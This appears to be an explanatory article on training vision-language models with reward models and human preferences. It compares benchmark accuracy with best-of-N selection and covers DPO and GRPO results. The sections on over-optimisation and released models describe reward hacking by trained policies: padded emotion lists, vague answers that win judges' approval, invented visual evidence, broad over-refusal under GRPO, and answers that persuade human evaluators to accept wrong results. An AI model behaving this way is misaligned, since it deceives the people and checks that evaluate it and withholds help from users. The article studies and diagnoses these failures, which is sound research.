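The two scorers were nearly tied on the informative categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, one scored 72.0% and the other 78.4%, a larger gap than sampling error would readily explain. The scorer that did worse on hallucination pairs did better on reasoning pairs, 63.4% to 56.8%, but with only 317 reasoning pairs that difference could be chance.

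The two sets of edits differ in where the change appears in the caption as well as in how visible it is. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and these captions average 150 words, so CLIP missed many edits because they came late in the text. The scorers may therefore have partly learned to attend to different parts of an answer. Whatever its cause, the difference between the scorers did not show up in their total scores on Multimodal RewardBench.

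The researchers then trained a scorer on 3,462 pairs of right and wrong answers, which they made by sorting a policy's own answers with automatic checks. Each scorer picked one of 16 captions for each of 1,000 image prompts, and the researchers measured how many of the chosen captions mentioned an object not in the picture. The policies' ordinary captions did so 37% of the time on average. The rate fell to 32% when the scorer trained on the policy's own answers picked the captions. The earlier scorers, trained on altered captions, did not lower the rate.

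The retrained scorer got 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, down from 67.9% for the scorer it replaced. Its accuracy on hallucination pairs fell from 76.9% to 68.8%, even though it had become better at finding captions with fewer hallucinations.

This result is limited because the automatic check used to evaluate the captions had also labelled the training captions, so the scorer may have learned that check's definition of a hallucination. The check detects only objects from a fixed list that are missing from the image, not false claims about colour or position. Benchmark scores also do not necessarily fall. Accuracy on the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2 hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, although the paper's abstract describes a fall on every benchmark. A 4-billion-parameter version that continued training from an existing scorer rose from 68.0% to 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, but the paper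 does not report whether it chose better captions.

### How both findings can hold

Pair accuracy and best-of-N measure different things. Suppose a scorer ranks 16 candidate answers, always putting the worst one first and the other 15 in the correct order. It ranks 105 of the 120 pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 87.5%, but best-of-16 always returns the worst answer. A scorer that always puts the best answer first and orders the rest at random has an expected accuracy of only 56%, but best-of-16 always returns the best answer.

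A benchmark pair usually contrasts two clearly different answers, often by different models, while the candidates in best-of-N also all come from one policy and tend to share its patterns and mistakes. The scorers trained on altered captions could usually detect a planted error but could not identify the most accurate of 16 real captions. The retrained scorer learned to make that comparison by training on the policy's own successes and failures. About 70% of its training pairs concerned right and wrong answers to questions, which may be why it did worse than before on benchmark pairs about other things.

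The correlation also depends on the range of judges compared. GPT-4o is far better than a weak open model at almost any visual task, so a comparison that includes both will tend to show a strong correlation. The October study, by contrast, compared scorers of similar design that were within a few points of each other. A benchmark can separate strong judges from weak ones and still be useless for choosing between two judges of similar quality.

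A scorer's value also depends on the policy's answers. On ordinary mathematics and knowledge questions, picking the most common answer among the candidates beat the October study's scorers by 1.4 to 3.8 points. On a harder set, where the 8-billion-parameter policy's most common answer was wrong for 32% of the questions, the smaller scorer beat the most common answer by 10.8 points and the larger one by 7.2, even though the larger one scored better on the informative benchmark categories. An untrained model that rated how probable each answer was beat the most common answer by 9.2 points, so most of the gain did not require a trained reward model.

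Benchmarks are therefore best used to rule out weak reward models. To choose among the rest, a developer can sample answers from the policy the reward model will be used with, have people label them, and see which reward model picks the best ones. The comparison should include a random choice, the policy's ordinary answer and, where answers can be counted, the most common one. It should also include the best answer in each set, which shows how much improvement was possible. In the captioning test, always choosing the best of the 16 candidates would have cut the hallucination rate from 37% to 8%, so the retrained scorer achieved about a sixth of the possible reduction.

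## Using the reward model to train a system, and noticing when it fails

The harm from a reward model's mistakes depends on how developers use its scores. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers have some feature, such as an invented detail, that makes the reward model wrongly score them above all others. Best-of-16 returns such an answer 15% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶), and best-of-64 does so 47% of the time. Reinforcement learning can push the rate much higher, because each update makes the feature more common in the answers that the next update learns from. DPO on a fixed set of pairs rewards the feature only if it is more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones.

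| Method | What it needs | How it exploits errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, and a reward model that stays accurate as the answers change | Finds high-scoring answers unlike any that annotators judged |
| DPO | Labelled pairs, preferably of answers the policy might give | Copies whatever separates chosen from rejected answers, including style |
| Best-of-N | A reward model, and N answers to every question | Picks overrated answers that the policy already gives |

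*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach if training found the exact optimum:

probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

If β is 0.1 and two answers start out equally likely, giving one a reward 0.2 higher makes it about seven times as likely as the other (e² is 7.4). Two answers with the same reward keep their original odds, so a reward model that gives a true caption and a false one the same reward doesn't make the policy any more likely to choose the true one over the false one.

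None of the training methods is best in every case. In *Beyond Reward Scoring* (October 2026), Zou, Hong and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on the same preference pairs to compare DPO, PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Of the three methods, GRPO did best on average over eight measures at 2 billion parameters, and PPO did best at 4 and 8 billion. DPO came second at every size.

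### The DPO loss and margin weighting

With the scores that DPO calculates from the policy itself, the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair becomes:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(P(chosen) / P₀(chosen)) − ln(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))])

P is an answer's probability under the policy, and P₀ is its probability under the starting model. Before training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket equals ln 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

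The bracket has the same value if the chosen answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. DPO can therefore lower the loss while making both answers less likely, which shifts probability to answers that nobody has judged. A common precaution is to add a supervised loss on the chosen answer. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang et al.) did this for most of its models, but *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu et al.) found that it worsened performance on most tasks, with counting an exception.

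Ordinary DPO uses the same β for every pair. Zhang and colleagues raise it for pairs that their reward model considers clear-cut:

β = β₀ × (1 + w × (1 − exp(−k × δ)))

Here δ is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. With a base value β₀ of 0.1, w and k both 0.5, and δ of 2, the exponential is 0.37 and β is 0.13. With these settings, β always stays between 0.1 and 0.15. If the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, the human label still counts at the base strength.

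A higher β strengthens the first updates from a pair (by about a third in this example) but weakens later ones, because the loss levels off sooner once the policy separates the two answers.

The table shows results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B before and after training on MM-RLHF with this method. All figures are percentages except the MMHal score, which runs from 0 to 6.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
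| Unsafe responses, average of six tests | 40.2 | 13.9 |
| WildVision win rate | 15.2 | 37.2 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench) | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| MMHal, answers with a hallucination | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| MMHal, average score | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| High-resolution images, English (MME-RealWorld) | 48.4 | 47.0 |
| High-resolution images, Chinese (MME-RealWorld) | 54.0 | 53.4 |

The largest gains are in conversation and safety, which the dataset covers directly. Two-thirds of the fall in unsafe responses comes from two tests built from VLGuard, a safety dataset that also supplied training questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on high-resolution images to their data, which contains few such images because they selected images by similarity, not resolution. The frozen image encoder may also have contributed.

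Including a type of question in the training data does not guarantee improvement on it either. The data had 500 images altered to mislead a model, yet targeted attacks with altered images succeeded in 40% of tests after training, up from 37% before. On MMHal, the score rose but the hallucination rate stayed the same, much as with Fact-RLHF and probably for the same reason.

These before-and-after figures combine the effects of the data and the weighting. Zhang and colleagues report a further gain from weighting in a smaller experiment, but Zou and colleagues did not find a consistent one. In their tests, margin-weighted DPO averaged 56.6 with the smallest model, against 60.4 for ordinary DPO, 67.3 against 70.7 with the middle size, and 73.6 against 73.4 with the largest. The quality of the reward model that supplies the margins limits how well the method works, so ordinary DPO is the safer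 default.

### Signs of over-optimisation

Length is the most familiar sign of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as part of the most common form. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), which trains a model to name people's emotions, gives a clear multimodal example. The reward ignored synonyms, so extra words carried no penalty and each one might match the reference answer. The model produced long lists of emotional words. When an answer is longer than the reference, one of the paper's remedies multiplies the reward by the reference length divided by the answer length, so a six-word answer with a three-word reference earns half the reward.

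A policy can also learn to give vague answers. In early experiments for *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two Zhipu AI models, the policy answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10". Asked for a speed in a relativity problem, it answered "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some AI judges gave such answers high rewards. The behaviour appeared only after more than 500 rounds of training, so a short trial run would not have revealed it.

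Refusals are harder to spot because they can look like progress on safety. Zou and colleagues used SIUO, a test of risks that arise from combining an image with text. It measures how often answers are safe, how often they are effective, and how often they are both. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Safe | Effective | Both | Average of eight measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
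| None | 43.7 | 92.2 | 40.7 | 70.9 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 83.2 | 37.2 | 70.7 |
| PPO | 50.3 | 88.0 | 43.1 | 72.0 |
| GRPO | 70.7 | 24.0 | 9.6 | 70.5 |

GRPO made many more answers safe but left few of them useful. Zou and colleagues suspect that the model refused too broadly, although they do not report how often it refused. The average of eight measures barely moved, partly because the model improved on open-ended conversation. A developer who looked only at the average, or only at safety, would have missed the problem.

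The sign of failure most specific to images is confident detail that the picture does not support. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a policy answers a chart question correctly but invents the visual evidence. The policies in the study were Qwen3-VL models trained with automated rewards, not human preferences, and a much larger Qwen3-VL model judged which answers exploited the reward. The paper's figures therefore show how policies respond to flawed rewards in general, as judged by a single AI model.

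The table gives the share of answers to safety questions that the judge classed as reward hacking.

| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Format only, with a strong incentive to refuse | 42.6 | 18.3 |
| With keywords from a reference answer | 25.5 | 11.9 |
| With a bonus for visual evidence, checked by keyword | 27.7 | 14.1 |

The bonus for visual evidence made the problem worse, probably because a policy could earn it by naming objects without looking for them. When an AI judge checked the evidence in answers about charts, the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the different results to how reliably the evidence was checked. But the two experiments also used different tasks. In the second, the same judge supplied the reward and measured the result, so the policy may partly have learned that judge's preferences.

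Average quality can also rise while many answers get worse. With the keyword reward, the 32-billion-parameter model improved on average, but the judge rated 26% of its answers worse than the model's answers from before reinforcement learning.

Switching algorithms does not reliably fix problems caused by a poor reward. Yao and colleagues found that GRPO was the most consistently resistant of three algorithms when the reward favoured a single refusal sentence, and they recommend it where a reward may be unreliable. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, however, GRPO produced the worst collapse in usefulness. The results don't strictly conflict, because Yao and colleagues did not test PPO, but they give no reason to trust any one algorithm with a poor reward.

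### Fresh pairs, human checks and limits on drift

As a policy changes, its answers become less like those in the preference data. One defence is to sample new answers from the current policy, label them and train again, but this helps only if the labels capture what makes one answer better than another. Yu and colleagues drew 32 answers per question from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and graded them against their checklists to make pairs for DPO. Training on these pairs raised the model's average score on three tests of diagrams, charts and reasoning from 81.1 to 82.7. When they instead sorted the same kind of samples by whether the final answer was correct, the average fell to 75.8.

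Repeating the process also helped. In a larger experiment on the company's own benchmark, Yu and colleagues split the data into three parts and updated the starting model after each one. The final model scored 61.0, compared with 59.3 after a single round. In an October 2026 study, Li and colleagues found that retraining a small scorer on a policy's own labelled answers reduced hallucinations in captions and raised generated images' pass rate on an automatic check by 5.4 points.

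Training with a reward model works only if the policy can produce some good answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter model and ranked them with reward models. The resulting preference pairs were far less useful than human-labelled pairs of other models' answers. On some hard multiple-choice questions, all eight samples were wrong, so there was no correct answer to rank first.

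Human spot checks can catch failures that the reward model shares with the policy. If a new kind of failure affects 2% of answers, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The sample should include harmless requests, because tests made only of harmful requests do not reveal over-refusal. Reviewers can also use Yao and colleagues' method, which compares each answer with the one the model gave before reinforcement learning and examines those whose reward rose. If failures are more common among those answers than overall, the reward is favouring them.

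*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes work by Wen and colleagues showing that people can also be fooled: preference training made models more persuasive, so human evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. Evaluators therefore need the full-resolution image and enough time to verify each claim.

A third defence is to limit how far the policy drifts from its starting point. In DPO, a higher β holds the policy closer. Yu and colleagues got their best results with β at 0.5, well above the base value of 0.1 in *MM-RLHF*. In reinforcement learning, the limits in released models can be very loose. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports a KL penalty intended to reduce reward hacking, with a coefficient of 0.00001 for prompts that a reward model scores. With that coefficient, the formula for the optimal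 policy implies that a reward lead of 0.001 would multiply an answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰ if training converged. The number of training steps and PPO's limit on each update probably restrain the policy more than this penalty does.

Penalties can also target the faulty words instead of the whole answer. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) introduces Perceval, a model that marks the tokens responsible for a hallucination so that training can penalize only those. During training, the share of answers that Perceval flagged fell and then levelled off. The paper treats this as evidence against reward hacking, arguing that the share would have kept falling if the policy were learning to produce hallucinations that Perceval misses. But the share includes only the hallucinations that Perceval detects, so it could level off in the same way while others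 went undetected. Ruling this out would require an independent check of the answers.

### Where released models use human preferences

Recent technical reports describe using automatic checks to supply the reward when an answer is definitely right or wrong, and preference models for open-ended requests. In the GLM report's example, a program can check whether a model has found the moment when something happens in a video, but can't strictly check a caption for the video.

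ByteDance's developers mix prompts that programs can check with general requests in every batch. The programs check mathematics and science problems, the positions of objects, visual puzzles and simple instructions. For general requests, a generative reward model provides the reward by comparing the policy's answer with a reference, in both orders. It receives the final answer without the reasoning before it, which leaves the policy free to reason in ways that annotators might not like.

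Part of that reward model's training data comes from human annotators, who compare several answers on a five-level scale, mark faults such as hallucinations and pick the answer that needs the least editing. The developers keep updating the guidelines and data as their standards change. To save time, they use the latest reward model to rank the answers before the annotators see them. If annotators tend to accept that ranking, the model's mistakes could carry over into the new labels. The reward model also helps select answers for supervised fine-tuning, so human preferences influence the policy before reinforcement learning begins.

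For the GLM models, the developers wrote separate checks for each subject. "43" and "43.0" are the same answer in mathematics but not when the task is to copy text from an image. For copied text, the reward is

1 − (number of character edits needed / length of the longer text)

so one wrong character in a ten-character sign earns 0.9. A reward model scores open-ended answers, and a text-based one, which can't check them against the picture, assesses fluency and whether the answer follows the instructions. Unlike ByteDance, the GLM developers dropped the KL penalty altogether.

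*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same division in a smaller model released in January 2026. Checkable answers, such as object locations, get automatic rewards, while a generative reward model compares open-ended answers in pairs. Additional model-based penalties are meant to discourage reward hacking.

The evidence for Qwen3-VL is less direct. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its training includes "General RL" for human preferences and "Reasoning RL" for logical consistency, but does not establish whether the reward comes from human comparisons. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three sources of reward in the general training of the earlier, text-only Qwen3: rules, an AI judge with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preference data. Qwen3-VL may use a similar mixture.

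*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains that developers adopted automatic checks partly to avoid reward hacking. But checks have loopholes too. In one GLM experiment, a poor check for questions about several images led to a collapse in every subject, including science, where the check was good. *Wrong the Same Way* compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a check, and the resulting policies differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy. The number of mistakes a check makes is therefore a poor guide to the damage they do. A rare mistake that the policy can repeat on many questions may do more harm than frequent mistakes that follow no pattern.

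### PrefMind: training the judge and the answerer together

A reward model's score tells a policy which answers are better but not why. Zou and colleagues developed PrefMind to teach the policy to make the judgement itself. It starts with two copies of the same Qwen3-VL model, a Generator that writes answers and a Critic that judges them, and updates both throughout training. For each preference pair:

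1. The Critic writes a critique and picks the better answer.
2. The Generator reads the critique, but not the Critic's choice, then writes its own and picks an answer.
3. The Critic reads the Generator's critique and judges the pair again.
4. If the Generator and the revised Critic both match the preference label, the Generator tries to improve on the chosen answer. The Critic compares the new answer with the old one in random order, without being told which is new, and its choice determines the Generator's reward.

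A judgement receives a reward of 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The Critic gains an extra 0.5 for correcting its first choice and loses an extra 1 for abandoning a correct one. The Generator also gains or loses reward when its critique leads to such a change. Pairs that fail the test in step 4 can return later in training.

PrefMind averaged 73.3 on the eight measures with 4 billion parameters and 76.4 with 8 billion, ahead of PPO's 72.0 and 74.7. It also avoided GRPO's collapse on SIUO, where 89% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers remained effective. With 2 billion parameters, it did worse than GRPO and DPO, perhaps because the smallest model could not make good use of the critiques.

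Better judgement does not seem to explain the gains. The 4-billion-parameter policies trained with PPO and GRPO judged preference pairs more accurately than PrefMind's Generator, but their answers improved less. The Critic's revised choices after the discussion were slightly less accurate on average than its first ones. Using separate models did matter, since the average rose by only 0.4 points when one model played both roles, compared with 2.4 when the models were separate.

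The paper describes its 39,369 training labels as human preferences, but 30,000 of them come from *Align Anything*, which AI models helped to label. The rest come from BeaverTails-V, whose labels may not be human. The labels cover only the original pairs, and no person judges the Generator's new answers during training, so the Generator can still learn to exploit the Critic's mistakes. GPT-4.1 did the scoring in the final tests that needed a judge.
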